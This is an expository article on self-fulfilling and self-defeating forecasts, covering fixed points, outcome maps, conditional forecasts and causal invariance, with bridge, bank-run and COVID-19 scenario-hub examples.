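# Reporting how an outcome depends on the forecast instead of a single forecast

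## Why a single published forecast can fail

Publishing a forecast about human behaviour can change that behaviour. If a newspaper reports a high chance that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money, making failure more likely. If a traffic service reports a clear road, drivers may fill it. Social scientists call a forecast self-fulfilling when publishing it helps make it true, and self-defeating when publishing it helps make it false. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that invalidated it (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*).

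Much of the later research is on finding a single forecast that stays correct after publication. Such a forecast may not exist, or there may be several with very different consequences. The forecaster can instead report how the outcome depends on the forecast it announces, or on how people react.

Suppose a forecaster must publish one probability for an event. The published probability, p, is the *announcement*. People's *reaction* is whatever they do after hearing it, such as taking another road or withdrawing a deposit. The *outcome map* is the function f that gives the probability f(p) the event would have if p were announced. (Anything else the forecaster is unsure about, such as the weather, is already averaged into f.) An announcement is a *fixed point* of the map if f(p) = p, which means the number is still correct after people have heard it and acted.

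Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use fixed points as their standard of honesty for a practical reason. If f(p) may be far from p, someone who hears p learns little about what will happen. When p equals f(p) or is close to it, people can use the forecast to plan.

### A bridge and a bank

Suppose a traffic service publishes the probability of a jam on a bridge each morning. If it announces 0.5 or more, enough drivers divert to bring the true probability down to 0.2. If it announces anything lower, drivers take the bridge as usual and the true probability is 0.8.

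Any forecast announced will be wrong, even if the service knows the drivers perfectly, including the exact numbers 0.2 and 0.8. A forecast of 0.5 or more is too high by at least 0.3, and a forecast below 0.5 is too low by more than 0.3. This is the *nonexistence problem*, in which the outcome map has no fixed point, meaning that no forecast matches the outcome it produces.

Correcting the forecast after each error doesn't help either. If a service announces 0.8, the outcome is 0.2. If it then announces 0.2, the outcome is 0.8, and the forecasts keep alternating for as long as the service corrects itself this way. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, discuss an extreme version of this case, in which the outcome is 1 for any prediction up to one half and 0 for any prediction above it. A model repeatedly refitted to the latest data then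 predicts 0, 1, 0, 1 without end.

Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability that a bank will fail. If the published probability is 0.5 or more, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.9. Otherwise, they leave their money in the bank, and it fails with probability 0.05.

Here the newspaper has two correct announcements. If it publishes 0.05, depositors stay and the chance of failure is indeed 0.05; if it publishes 0.9, they run and the chance is indeed 0.9. This is the *selection problem*: the outcome map has several fixed points, so something must decide which of them the forecaster announces. A record of past accuracy will not settle the matter. A newspaper that announced 0.9 for many such banks would see about nine in ten of them fail, and would look like an excellent forecaster. (If someone pays the newspaper for accuracy, the payment may itself tilt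 the choice.)

The two examples differ in how people respond to one another. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers choosing a route are hermits because each wants the road that the others avoid, while depositors are trackers because nobody wants to be the last to withdraw. A forecast that shifts expectations therefore tends to move traffic away from the predicted level and withdrawals towards it.

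### The results of 1954

The formal reply to Morgenstern came in two papers from 1954. Herbert Simon studied elections, where a published poll may draw voters to the leader (the bandwagon effect) or to the candidate who is behind (the underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. They distinguished a private prediction, which changes nothing because the forecaster doesn't share it, from a public one, and asked when a public prediction can come true despite the changes it causes.

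In their model, as Palacio-Vera describes it, the market price of a commodity depends on the price suppliers expect, which in turn depends on the published forecast. Solving the market equations gives the actual price as a function of the published one, which is an outcome map for prices. The main result is that a correct public prediction exists if this function is continuous and bounded. Simon reached the same conclusion for vote shares. Both papers use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology about continuous maps from a region into itself.

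For a single probability, the proof needs only school calculus. Let g(p) = f(p) − p be the gap between the outcome and the announcement. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so g(0) is at least zero and g(1) is at most zero. If f is continuous, so is g, and a continuous function can't change sign without passing through zero. Therefore g(p) = 0, which means f(p) = p, for some p from 0 to 1.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the argument with a drawing. A pencil line from the left edge of a square to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast, if the pencil never lifts or leaves the square. The bridge's outcome map has a jump, which is like lifting the pencil, so it can pass from one side of the diagonal to the other without meeting it.

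```
chance of a jam, f(p)

1.0 |                    .
0.9 |                  .
0.8 |==========o     .
0.7 |              .
0.6 |            .
0.5 |          .
0.4 |        .
0.3 |      .
0.2 |    .     *==========
0.1 |  .
0.0 |.____________________
     0        0.5        1
          announcement, p
```

The dotted diagonal shows where the outcome equals the announcement, and the double line is the map. The map's left half lies above the diagonal and its right half lies below, so if the map were unbroken, it would have to cross the diagonal. But it drops from 0.8 to 0.2 at p = 0.5, and the diagonal passes through the gap without touching the map. The circle marks the open end of the upper branch, and the star marks the start of the lower one.

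If the drivers are a little less uniform, there is a fixed point again. Suppose that the share who divert rises steadily as the announcement goes from 0.4 to 0.6, so that the chance of a jam falls along a straight line from 0.8 to 0.2. On that stretch f(p) = 2 − 3p, and 0.5 is a fixed point. But a small mistake in the announcement causes a larger error in the forecast. An announcement of 0.52, two percentage points above the fixed point, would lead to a probability of 0.44, so the forecast would be off by eight points. With a steeper line, the error would be larger.

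Continuity guarantees a correct announcement but isn't necessary for one, since the bank's map also jumps and has two fixed points. If a map's jumps all go upward, it still has a correct announcement. It starts at or above the diagonal on the left and ends at or below it on the right, and it can only come down along an unbroken stretch, where it meets the diagonal. The bridge has no correct announcement because its map jumps downward past the diagonal.

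### Whether real reactions are continuous

Critics of the 1954 papers have mostly attacked the assumption of continuity. In a 1998 letter defending his book *Impossibility*, John Barrow argued that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete systems such as choices. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem: A refutation* (1982) had already disputed Simon's proof. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Henshel's later view that continuous reaction functions misdescribe society and that the result therefore rarely applies.

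Barrow's version seems too strong. A driver's choice is discrete, but the outcome map takes an announced probability to a resulting probability, which can still vary smoothly. Vote shares move in steps of one vote, but if voters change their minds one at a time as the announced share rises, some announcement will be within one vote's share of the result, which is close enough for practical purposes.

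The assumption is hard to defend when many people change their behavior at the same number, which is not unusual. Farina and Perdomo note that jumps commonly arise wherever someone acts on a prediction by comparing it with a cutoff, as when schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set value. A navigation app that rerouted all its users at a forecast of 0.5 would cause the same kind of jump at the bridge. Henshel's complaint is strongest in these cases, and how often the nonexistence problem arises in practice depends on how often people share a threshold.

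A correct public forecast can also fail to exist for other reasons. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a model of a whole exchange economy under uncertainty. He found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

### What a fixed point leaves open

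Where the theorem does apply, it guarantees at least one correct announcement and sets no upper limit on their number. Oesterheld and colleagues give a bank-run example with a perfectly smooth map:

f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The subtracted term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so all three are fixed points. The middle one is a tipping point. Announcing 0.7 would lead to 0.718, and announcing 0.5 would lead to 0.476, so a forecaster who starts near 0.6 and keeps adjusting to the latest result moves away from it. A stronger condition guarantees exactly one fixed point. It requires that any change in the announcement move the outcome by at most some fixed fraction, below one, of that change. Bank runs are a natural case in which this condition fails, because fear of a run leads to withdrawals that increase the fear.

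A correct forecast can still be a bad one to publish. The newspaper that publishes 0.9 is right, but its readers would have been far better off with 0.05. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) shows that correct forecasts can also predict outcomes poorly. He constructs a case in which predictions match the true probabilities they bring about but explain none of the variation in outcomes, although other predictions would have made outcomes easier to predict.

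Perdomo observes that the 1954 papers proved that a fixed point exists but gave no efficient way to find it. Palacio-Vera adds that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know every equation of the market, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast, since each degree of belief gives a different map with a different fixed point. He illustrates this with a group of trackers whose behaviour settles at half of whatever the forecaster announces. A forecaster who knows about the halving and publishes 7/8 can privately predict 7/16 and be right, but the published number will be wrong.

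Some recent proposals make small changes to the single forecast. One is to randomise it. The traffic service could announce 0.49 or 0.50 each morning with roughly equal probability. Jams would then occur on about half of all mornings, which matches the average announcement. Perdomo proves that randomised forecasts can match outcomes in this averaged sense however abruptly people react. Farina and Perdomo prove a related result in performative prediction, the study in machine learning of predictive models whose use changes the data they predict. They show that a random mixture of models can be stable under refitting even when no single model is. These results are a mathematical advance, but they are little help to a driver who hears 0.49 on a given morning and faces a 0.8 chance of a jam. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) instead replaces the number with a set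 of estimates. It proves that a suitably self-consistent set always exists, and that the set reduces to the ordinary point estimate when the announcement has no influence.

Three other kinds of report don't require the forecaster to find a probability that stays correct after it is announced. The forecaster can publish the outcome map. For the bridge, this gives a 0.8 chance of a jam after any announcement below 0.5 and a 0.2 chance after any other. It can also give a separate forecast for each reaction, such as 0.2 if drivers divert and 0.8 if they come. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) analyses this approach. Or it can give the probability if nobody acts on the forecast, which is 0.8 for the bridge and 0.05 for the bank.

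## The outcome map: one outcome for every possible announcement

The outcome maps of the bridge and the bank each fit into two lines.

| If the traffic service announces | Chance of a jam |
|---|---|
| less than 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.2 |

| If the newspaper publishes | Chance that the bank fails |
|---|---|
| less than 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.9 |

Both tables are correct, although the bridge has no correct single forecast and the bank has two. In the bridge table, both lines are true: a jam follows with probability 0.8 if the service announces 0.3, and with probability 0.2 if it announces 0.7. Both 0.3 and 0.7 would be wrong as forecasts, but the table lists them only as possible announcements and gives the forecast for each in the right-hand column.

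A single forecast p is correct if p = f(p). Because p appears on both sides, the forecaster has to solve an equation, which may have no solution or several. Let m(a) be the probability that a reported map gives for the announcement a. The map m is correct if m(a) = f(a) for every a. This leaves no equation to solve, because f itself is always the only correct map, even if f has jumps. The forecaster may not know f, however.

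A reader of the correct map can also recover any correct single forecasts, by looking for announcements that equal their own outcomes.

### What the condition takes for granted

Writing f(a) assumes that people react to the announcement and to nothing else the forecaster produces. If drivers also read the table, the chance of a jam would depend on both the announcement and the map, and the condition would become m(a) = f(a, m). The map would then appear on both sides of the equation, just as p did. We assume people hear only the announcement until the later section on people who react to the map itself, which tests that assumption.

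Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) make a version of the same assumption for machine learning in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. They study models that make predictions about individuals, and assume that the outcome depends on the prediction a person receives and not on the specifics of the model that produced it. For example, a lender that estimates a high risk of default charges the applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The assumption seems reasonable if the applicant sees only the interest rate, but less so if they have studied the scoring formula and rearranged their finances to suit it.

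The map must also stay the same over time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the basic distribution map of performative prediction as stateless, meaning that the same model leads to the same data whenever someone deploys it. But drivers remember past forecasts, so if the service announces 0.6 every morning and the bridge is usually clear, some of them will stop diverting, and last month's table will be out of date.

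### Who receives the map

The predictor can give the map privately to someone who then makes one announcement, or publish it to everyone. These two procedures leave different things undecided.

Under private delivery, the public still hears a single number, so the assumption about reactions has a fair chance of holding. But the person with the table has to choose that number. The newspaper's editor can publish 0.05 or 0.9 and be right either way, and nothing in the table favours one over the other. Any probability announced by the official responsible for the bridge will be wrong, and the table shows in advance by how much. The nonexistence and selection problems therefore remain for whoever makes the announcement, but the predictor's question has one right answer.

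The AI design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a Predictor and a Scaffold. The Predictor estimates probabilities from a fixed body of evidence, and its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. The Scaffold is separate code that decides whether to release an answer, and it can first ask the Predictor how likely the release is to cause harm. A query can request one entry of the map by stipulating what the system releases and asking what would happen next. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* points out that the Predictor needs no fixed point to answer such a query, and that the choice among several self-consistent answers arises only at the Scaffold.

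The person choosing may also prefer to announce nothing, so a complete table needs a row for silence. The lattice paper includes one and treats it as the baseline in which the oracle refuses to answer. But silence can have effects too, since drivers who are used to a forecast every morning may wonder why there isn't one.

When the table goes straight to the public, no intermediary settles which line applies. Suppose the service prints the bridge's table in the morning paper and announces no number. A driver learns that the chance of a jam is 0.2 if the service announces 0.5 or more and 0.8 if it announces less, but it hasn't announced either. If the driver thinks the service will announce 0.5 or more with probability w, the chance of a jam is 0.2w + 0.8(1 − w), which can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 because the table doesn't give w. If the service then announces 0.6, drivers who have read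 the table can see that the bridge should be clear and may head for it, so the table's 0.2 may be wrong.

A list of the possible outcomes, which for the bridge is 0.2 and 0.8, leaves out which announcement leads to which outcome. The lattice paper finds that readers learn almost nothing from reports that give only this list. If the bridge's two outcomes were swapped, so that low announcements led to 0.2 and high ones to 0.8, the list would stay the same, but the map would have two correct announcements instead of none.

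### How large a map can get

A probability rounded to a whole percentage can take 101 values, from 0 to 100, so its map is a manageable table of at most 101 entries. But if the service announces probabilities for the bridge and a nearby tunnel together, drivers can respond to the combination, and the table needs 101 × 101 = 10,201 entries. With three roads, it needs more than a million.

The map also needs more entries when predictions are about individuals. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) discusses schools that predict each student's chance of graduating. Its outcome map, written p\*(x, ŷ), gives the probability that a student with characteristics x graduates if the system predicts ŷ. Each kind of student has a separate map, so a thousand different students with predictions in whole percentages require 101,000 entries, provided that each student's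 outcome depends only on their own prediction. If the students compete for a limited number of tutoring places, a prediction about one affects the others, and the map needs an entry for every combination of predictions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues leave such spill-over effects to future work.

A full table is impossible for an AI system that answers in free text. Ten words drawn from a vocabulary of a thousand can form 10³⁰ sequences. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list, and real answers are longer.

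### Shorter maps and what they hide

Allowing fewer announcements shortens a map. An oracle that may answer with any set of whole percentages has 2¹⁰¹ possible answers, about 2.5 × 10³⁰. If it may answer only with an interval between two whole percentages, it has 5,151, not counting silence. The lattice paper restricts answers in this way and rounds the ends of each interval outwards, so that the rounded answer never claims more precision than the exact one. Rounding a single number can make the forecast less accurate. On the smoothed bridge, where f(p) = 2 − 3p near the fixed point, rounding the correct announcement by half a percentage point would leave the forecast two points away from the resulting probability.

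The two-line tables above group all the announcements that cause the same reaction. Grouping loses no information if the reactions within each group are the same, but on the smoothed bridge they differ. A forecaster who grouped all announcements from 0.4 to 0.6 and gave their average outcome would report 0.5 for the whole group, even though announcing 0.42 leads to 0.74.

Suppose the service lists outcomes only for announcements that are multiples of 10%. For the bridge, it reports 0.8 at an announcement of 0.4 and 0.2 at 0.5, and a reader can't tell what happens in between. The outcome may stay at 0.8 and then drop suddenly at 0.5, as it does in the original example. Or it may fall steadily along the line 3.2 − 6p, in which case an announcement of about 0.457 would be correct. Both maps match all eleven listed points, but only the second has a fixed point.

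A limit on how quickly outcomes can change, such as the sensitivity limit Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use, would help here. For a single probability, a map is ε-sensitive if changing the announcement changes the outcome by at most ε times as much. With ε = 3 and entries at whole percentages, every unlisted announcement is within half a percentage point of a listed one, so using the nearest entry gives an error of at most 1.5 points. But a map with a jump isn't ε-sensitive for any ε, and the limit is a claim about people that can't be proved from the table.

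Fitting a straight line to the map reduces it to two numbers. For the bridge, the best line by least squares, with all announcements weighted equally, is 0.95 − 0.9p. It crosses the diagonal at 0.5, so a reader would conclude that 0.5 is a correct announcement, but announcing 0.5 leads to 0.2. A more flexible curve has the same problem because, by the pencil argument, any unbroken curve that stays between 0 and 1 has a fixed point. If the map has no fixed points, such a curve will therefore always indicate a correct announcement where none exists.

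The predictor can answer queries about the map one at a time, which may be the only practical method for free text. The operator proposes an answer, and the predictor estimates what would follow if the system released it. No one writes out the whole map, so the operator sees only the entries they ask about. The order of the questions also matters. In an example from the lattice paper, a founder asks for her startup's chance of success. The chance is 0.4 with no forecast, and forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be correct if announced. An operator who asks about announcing 0.4 gets an outcome of about 0.31. Asking about 0.31 gives 0.23, asking about 0.23 gives 0.17, and the answers approach 0.1. The operator finds a correct forecast but may never learn that 0.8 and 0.9 would also be correct, and much better for the founder.

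A forecaster can also tailor the shortened map to the decisions that people will make with it. Kim and Perdomo warn that the true map may be too complex to learn or even to write down, but they prove that a simpler stand-in can often serve instead. The user names a collection of objectives, such as accurate forecasts or more students graduating, and a collection of decision rules to compete with. For each objective, choosing predictions as if the stand-in were true then does nearly as well as the best of those rules. The size of the stand-in depends on how complicated the objectives and rules are, on the number of possible predictions and on how much error the user accepts, but not on the complexity of the true map. The result guarantees good decisions for the named objectives, but individual entries in the stand-in may be inaccurate. It therefore offers no guarantee to someone who brings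 a new objective or wants to know what would follow from one particular announcement.

### One test per occasion

Each morning the service makes one announcement and drivers react to it, so that morning's traffic tests only one entry of the map. Even that test is weak, because a single jam could occur whether its probability was 0.8 or 0.2.

Suppose the service always announces 0.6, and jams occur on a fifth of mornings. Both the correct table and a false one that gives a jam probability of 0.2 after every announcement fit this record. Even years of data won't distinguish them while the service announces only 0.6. But an official who believed the false table would think 0.2 was an honest forecast and announce it, and the probability of a jam would then be 0.8.

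*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* calls a set of conditional forecasts observationally correct if it is right for every condition that can occur once the forecasts are out, and counterfactually correct if it is right for the conditions that can't. The forecasts affect which conditions can occur. For example, if an official reads that low announcements lead to terrible jams and so never makes one, no traffic data will test that forecast.

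Grouping makes testing quicker because every announcement below 0.5 counts as evidence for the same line. It is legitimate only if those announcements cause the same reaction, which also needs testing. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a model always gives the same prediction to people with the same characteristics, so its records contain no example of such a person receiving a different one.

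The most direct remedy is to vary the announcement at random, so that every entry has some chance of being tested. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) recounts a similar result from 2011 for forecasts that are conditional on a decision maker's actions. If the decision maker gives every action some chance of being taken, they can reward forecasters in a way that elicits accurate forecasts for all the actions. The paper adds that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random. At the bridge, a random announcement would at worst cause bad traffic for a morning. For the bank, it would mean sometimes publishing a 0.9 probability of failure when the bank would otherwise almost certainly survive, to see whether its depositors run.

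## Forecasts conditional on how people react

An outcome map combines how people react to an announcement with what happens once they have reacted. A *reaction-conditional forecast* gives the outcome for each reaction but does not include how people react to announcements.

| If | then |
|---|---|
| drivers divert | a jam has probability 0.2 |
| drivers take the bridge as usual | a jam has probability 0.8 |
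| depositors withdraw their money | the bank fails with probability 0.9 |
| depositors stay | the bank fails with probability 0.05 |

The traffic service can fill in its lines without knowing how drivers respond to forecasts. If drivers lose trust in the service and start to divert only when the forecast reaches 0.7, the outcome map changes but these lines stay the same. The report is also short because it needs one entry for each thing people might do, rather than one for each number the service might announce.

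A conditional forecast doesn't give the overall chance of a jam. To work that out, a driver needs the probability that other drivers will divert. If the service published that number too, drivers would react to it and the original problem would return. An official who can send traffic onto another road doesn't need the probability, because she decides which condition holds. A depositor controls only her own account, so she still has to guess what everyone else will do, and the bank could still have a run or avoid one.

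### The path from forecast to outcome

People can react to a reaction-conditional forecast too. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, by Philip Boeken, Onno Zoeter and Joris Mooij, works out when its entries stay correct anyway. The authors draw a causal graph, with an arrow wherever one thing directly influences another:

```
forecast F  -->  reaction A  -->  outcome Y
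```

Here F is the whole report, so people may read every line of it before they react. The entries stay correct if the graph has *forecast-invariance*, which means that once the reaction is given, the outcome no longer depends on the forecast. In symbols,

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

where do(F) means that the forecaster publishes F. At the bridge, the forecast may decide whether drivers divert. But on a morning when they do divert, the chance of a jam is 0.2 whatever the service published.

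The right-hand side of the equation doesn't contain F, so P(Y | A) is the only correct conditional forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* gives the same explanation for forecasts conditional on a decision maker's action, but warns that the forecaster may now want to influence that action.

The best-known forecasts of this kind are probably the temperature projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which give future temperatures for each of several emissions scenarios. Governments may cut emissions in response to a projection. That changes which scenario comes about, but not how much warming a given path of emissions causes.

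One can check a causal graph for forecast-invariance using *d-separation*, a standard test that traces every route between F and Y, whichever way the arrows point. A variable on a route normally blocks it if the forecast is conditional on that variable. But a variable where two arrows meet head to head blocks the route unless the forecast is conditional on it or on something it influences. If no route stays open, A *separates* F from Y. The head-to-head case matters when a hidden cause, such as roadworks, affects both the reaction and the outcome, which a later section discusses. Without such hidden causes, separation just means that every chain of arrows from the forecast to the outcome passes through the reaction.

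If a conditional forecast describes the reaction too vaguely, its correct value can still depend on the announcement. On the smoothed bridge, where f(p) = 2 − 3p, announcing 0.52 leads 60% of the responsive drivers to divert, and the chance of a jam is 0.44. Announcing 0.58 leads 90% to divert, and the chance is 0.26. A line that begins "if most of these drivers divert" covers both cases, so no single probability is correct for it. A separate line for each 10% step in the share who divert would mostly fix this, because the nearest line would be off by at most 0.03.

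### What the graph alone can guarantee

Suppose a forecaster knows which arrows the graph contains, but not how strong the influences are or what form they take. Theorem 1 of the paper states that a correct conditional forecast is then guaranteed to exist exactly when A separates F from Y.

One direction follows from what we have already seen, because separation implies forecast-invariance, and P(Y | A) is then correct. For the other direction, the paper shows that if any chain of arrows bypasses the reaction, the influences along that chain could take a form that makes every conditional forecast wrong.

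Their construction can be adapted to the bank by adding a central bank that reads the report in the newspaper. If 0.9 appears on any line, the central bank lends so freely that the bank fails with probability only 0.1, whatever depositors do. If 0.9 doesn't appear, the central bank offers no help and the bank fails with probability 0.9, again whatever depositors do. If depositors might either run or stay after any report, then a report that includes 0.9 is wrong on any line where it appears, and a report that doesn't is wrong on every line.

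No real central bank would behave like this, but a forecaster can't rule it out from the graph alone. The theorem covers only what a forecaster can conclude from the graph, so someone who knows more about how people behave may know that a correct forecast exists even without separation.

### The Covid-19 example

The paper's main example is a forecast of the probability that Covid-19 cases will be high. Policy makers introduce social distancing if the forecast is above one half. In this simplified world, cases are always low with distancing and always high without it.

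Every single forecast therefore fails: a forecast of one half or less leads to many cases, and a higher one leads to few.

Now suppose the forecaster publishes two probabilities of many cases, 1 without distancing and 0 with it. Policy makers introduce distancing because it has the lower probability, and cases stay low, as predicted. The forecast for no distancing is also correct, because there would have been many cases without it.

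In this version, policy makers compare two numbers instead of comparing one number with a threshold. This change is not why the conditional forecast succeeds, since both lines would still be right if policy makers ignored the report or decided by tossing a coin.

A less extreme version appears in a talk by Boeken (2026), *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*. The event has probability 0.8 without intervention and 0.25 with it, and policy makers intervene if the forecast is above 0.5. As at the bridge, no single forecast is correct. If policy makers instead intervened only after low forecasts, perhaps because high ones persuaded them that intervention was hopeless, 0.25 and 0.8 would both be correct single forecasts, and the forecaster would face the selection problem. The number of correct single forecasts therefore depends on how people respond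 to the forecast. The conditional forecast is 0.8 without intervention and 0.25 with it in both cases, because it doesn't include a prediction of that response.

### Reactions that can occur and reactions that can't

In the Covid-19 example, publishing the correct report makes distancing certain, so nobody sees what would have happened without it. Only the report's line for distancing then counts towards observational correctness, while the line for no distancing counts towards counterfactual correctness. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij define the true value for a reaction that can't occur as the probability of the outcome if someone imposed that reaction anyway.

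A bad forecast can go uncorrected because there is no evidence about the other line. In Boeken's numbers, the event has probability 0.8 without intervention and 0.25 with it. Suppose a forecaster reports 0.8 without intervention and 0.9 with it. Policy makers who want the event to be less likely don't intervene. The event then happens with probability 0.8, as reported, so the forecast is observationally correct. No later data will show that the 0.9 is wrong, because the report has put everyone off trying the intervention.

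A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record while giving harmful advice. The same paper shows that ordinary payments for accuracy can even encourage such advice. The later section on paying forecasters covers this problem.

### A second channel at the bank

Suppose that the newspaper publishes one probability that the bank will fail if depositors stay and another if they run. Banks that lend to this one read the report too. If the number for "depositors stay" is 0.1 or more, they charge higher interest rates, which weakens the bank so much that it fails with probability 0.15 even if every depositor stays. If the number is below 0.1, they keep their usual rates and that probability is 0.05.

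```
              depositors
            /            \
  forecast                 failure
            \            /
               lenders

  (all arrows run from left to right)
```

The lower route bypasses the depositors, so conditioning on what they do doesn't separate the forecast from the outcome. The newspaper would be right if it published either 0.05 or 0.15 on the "depositors stay" line, so the selection problem recurs within that line. Depositors behave identically in both cases, and the extra ten percentage points of risk come entirely from what the newspaper printed.

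The nonexistence problem can return in the same way. Suppose that instead of charging more, lenders respond to a number of 0.1 or higher with cheap emergency loans, which lower the risk to 0.05. Without these loans, the risk is 0.15. Then any number below 0.1 leads to a risk of 0.15, and any number of 0.1 or higher leads to a risk of 0.05. No number on that line is correct, even though the newspaper has made its forecast conditional on everything depositors do.

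To repair the forecast, the newspaper can add lenders to the condition. If higher rates also make a run slightly more dangerous, the report might look like this:

| | Lenders keep usual rates | Lenders charge more |
|---|---|---|
| Depositors stay | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Depositors run | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The report can now affect whether the bank fails only through the reactions in the condition. This remains true if lenders also watch depositors, or depositors watch lenders, as long as no hidden cause affects both the reactions and the failure. The four entries are then the only correct ones, whatever the newspaper publishes and whoever reads it.

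The repair makes the report longer, harder to test and harder to use. Each extra yes-or-no reaction doubles the number of entries, so a report that covered ten such reactions would have 1,024. Each occasion still tests only one entry, and many combinations of reactions may never occur. A regulator who can persuade depositors to stay could previously read off a single number, but now also has to know what lenders will do. If nobody outside the market can see the rates that lenders charge, no one will be sure afterwards which entry applied.

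The newspaper also has to know that lenders matter. Similarly, a forecast of a jam at the bridge might lead some drivers to set out earlier or the police to send officers to direct traffic. A forecaster who overlooks one of these reactions will wrongly think the forecast is invariant. The paper concedes that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice, which seems to be the main weakness of the approach.

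### The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

From December 2020, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub brought together several teams of disease modellers to produce conditional forecasts on a large scale. They projected what would happen months ahead if certain conditions held. A sister project, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, predicted the next one to four weeks. Such short-term forecasts avoid part of the problem because they leave little time for new policies to change the outcome.

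*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) compared the Hub's projections from 14 public rounds, released between February 2021 and November 2022, with what happened. Nearly every round had four scenarios, which combined two uncertain factors at two levels each. For example, a round might combine low or high vaccination with a less or more transmissible variant. For each scenario, between four and nine teams projected weekly cases, hospitalisations and deaths over 12 to 52 weeks, and the Hub combined their results into one probabilistic projection.

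Only some of these conditions involve how people might react to a forecast. Vaccination and social distancing depend on choices that a projection might influence. *Potential impact of annual vaccination with reformulated COVID-19 vaccines* describes a round conditioned on a policy choice, with health authorities recommending a new vaccine to nobody, to people aged 65 and over, or to everyone. But how easily a variant spreads is a biological fact that no forecast changes. Fixing it removes a source of uncertainty but doesn't account for how publishing the forecast affects the outcome.

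According to Howerton and colleagues, two of the 2022 rounds of projections directly informed the decision to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages that September. This influence isn't a problem if the projections are conditional on vaccination. But a frightening projection might also have led people to wear masks or stay at home, and most later rounds didn't include these reactions in their conditions. The evaluation measures accuracy, which can't show how much the projections affected outcomes in these ways.

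### Checking scenarios that never quite came true

If one scenario assumes that 70% of people get vaccinated and another assumes 80%, but 76% do, neither assumption holds. A projection can then be inaccurate because its assumption was false or because the models were wrong. Howerton and colleagues tried to separate these two sources of error.

They first checked whether reality had fallen between the low and high levels in the scenarios. Of the 28 factors in the public rounds, 19 had enough data to check. For 14 of these, the true value fell between the two levels for most of the period that had weekly levels. Vaccination was surprisingly hard to bracket. In one round, true coverage lay between the two assumed paths in only 3 of 26 weeks.

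New variants were a bigger problem. In 7 of the 14 rounds, a variant that the scenarios didn't account for became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. The Omicron variant made one further round obsolete before the Hub could release it. *Comparison between simulated scenarios and Swedish COVID-19 cases throughout the pandemic* reports that the Delta variant undermined one set of Swedish scenarios, which the public health agency replaced within a month.

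To judge the models themselves, Howerton and colleagues discarded the 79 of 400 projection weeks that came after an unanticipated variant had passed half of national infections. For the remaining weeks, they kept the scenario closest to what had happened, or two scenarios with equal weight where the data didn't show which was closer. They scored the projections only on what was left, which they called the "plausible scenario-weeks."

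The combined projection beat a simple model that assumed current levels would continue. On a standard measure that penalises both misses and wide ranges, its error was 46% lower for cases, 39% lower for hospitalisations and 58% lower for deaths. The projection did worse than the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, with errors about 1.4 times as large for hospitalisations and twice as large for deaths. That comparison is not quite even, because the four-week forecasts used much more recent data, while the projections benefited from evaluators choosing the best-fitting scenario afterwards.

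The projections were also overconfident. Ranges that should have contained the outcome 95% of the time did so about 79% of the time, even in the plausible weeks. The evaluation's abstract describes this as near the target, which seems generous, since the ranges missed about one outcome in five instead of one in twenty. A typical individual model's ranges contained the outcome only around 40% of the time. The combined projection's central estimate showed a rise in only 24% of the periods when infections, hospitalisations or deaths were rising, which is when hospitals most need a warning.

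A projection could be wrong even when its condition came true. In a round on the Delta variant, actual vaccination and transmissibility fell within the range the scenarios assumed, yet the projections missed the size and timing of the wave. Howerton and colleagues suggest that vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast and that people had changed their behaviour during a quiet early summer. For the first Omicron wave, actual conditions again fell within the scenarios' range, and the projections followed the epidemic closely.

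If the models were good and the evaluators had picked the right scenarios, the plausible scenario-weeks should have had the lowest errors. They did in 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, a scenario further from reality had errors at least as low, or including the discarded weeks didn't increase the error. Some projections were evidently right for the wrong reasons, so an accurate projection is weak evidence that the model correctly represents how the condition affects the outcome.

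The evaluators couldn't check the conditions on social distancing and masks because they found no compliance data that matched the scenarios. Distancing and mask-wearing are the reactions in Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij's example, and they seem the most likely reactions to a gloomy forecast. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* recommends choosing, from the start, conditions that can be measured later.

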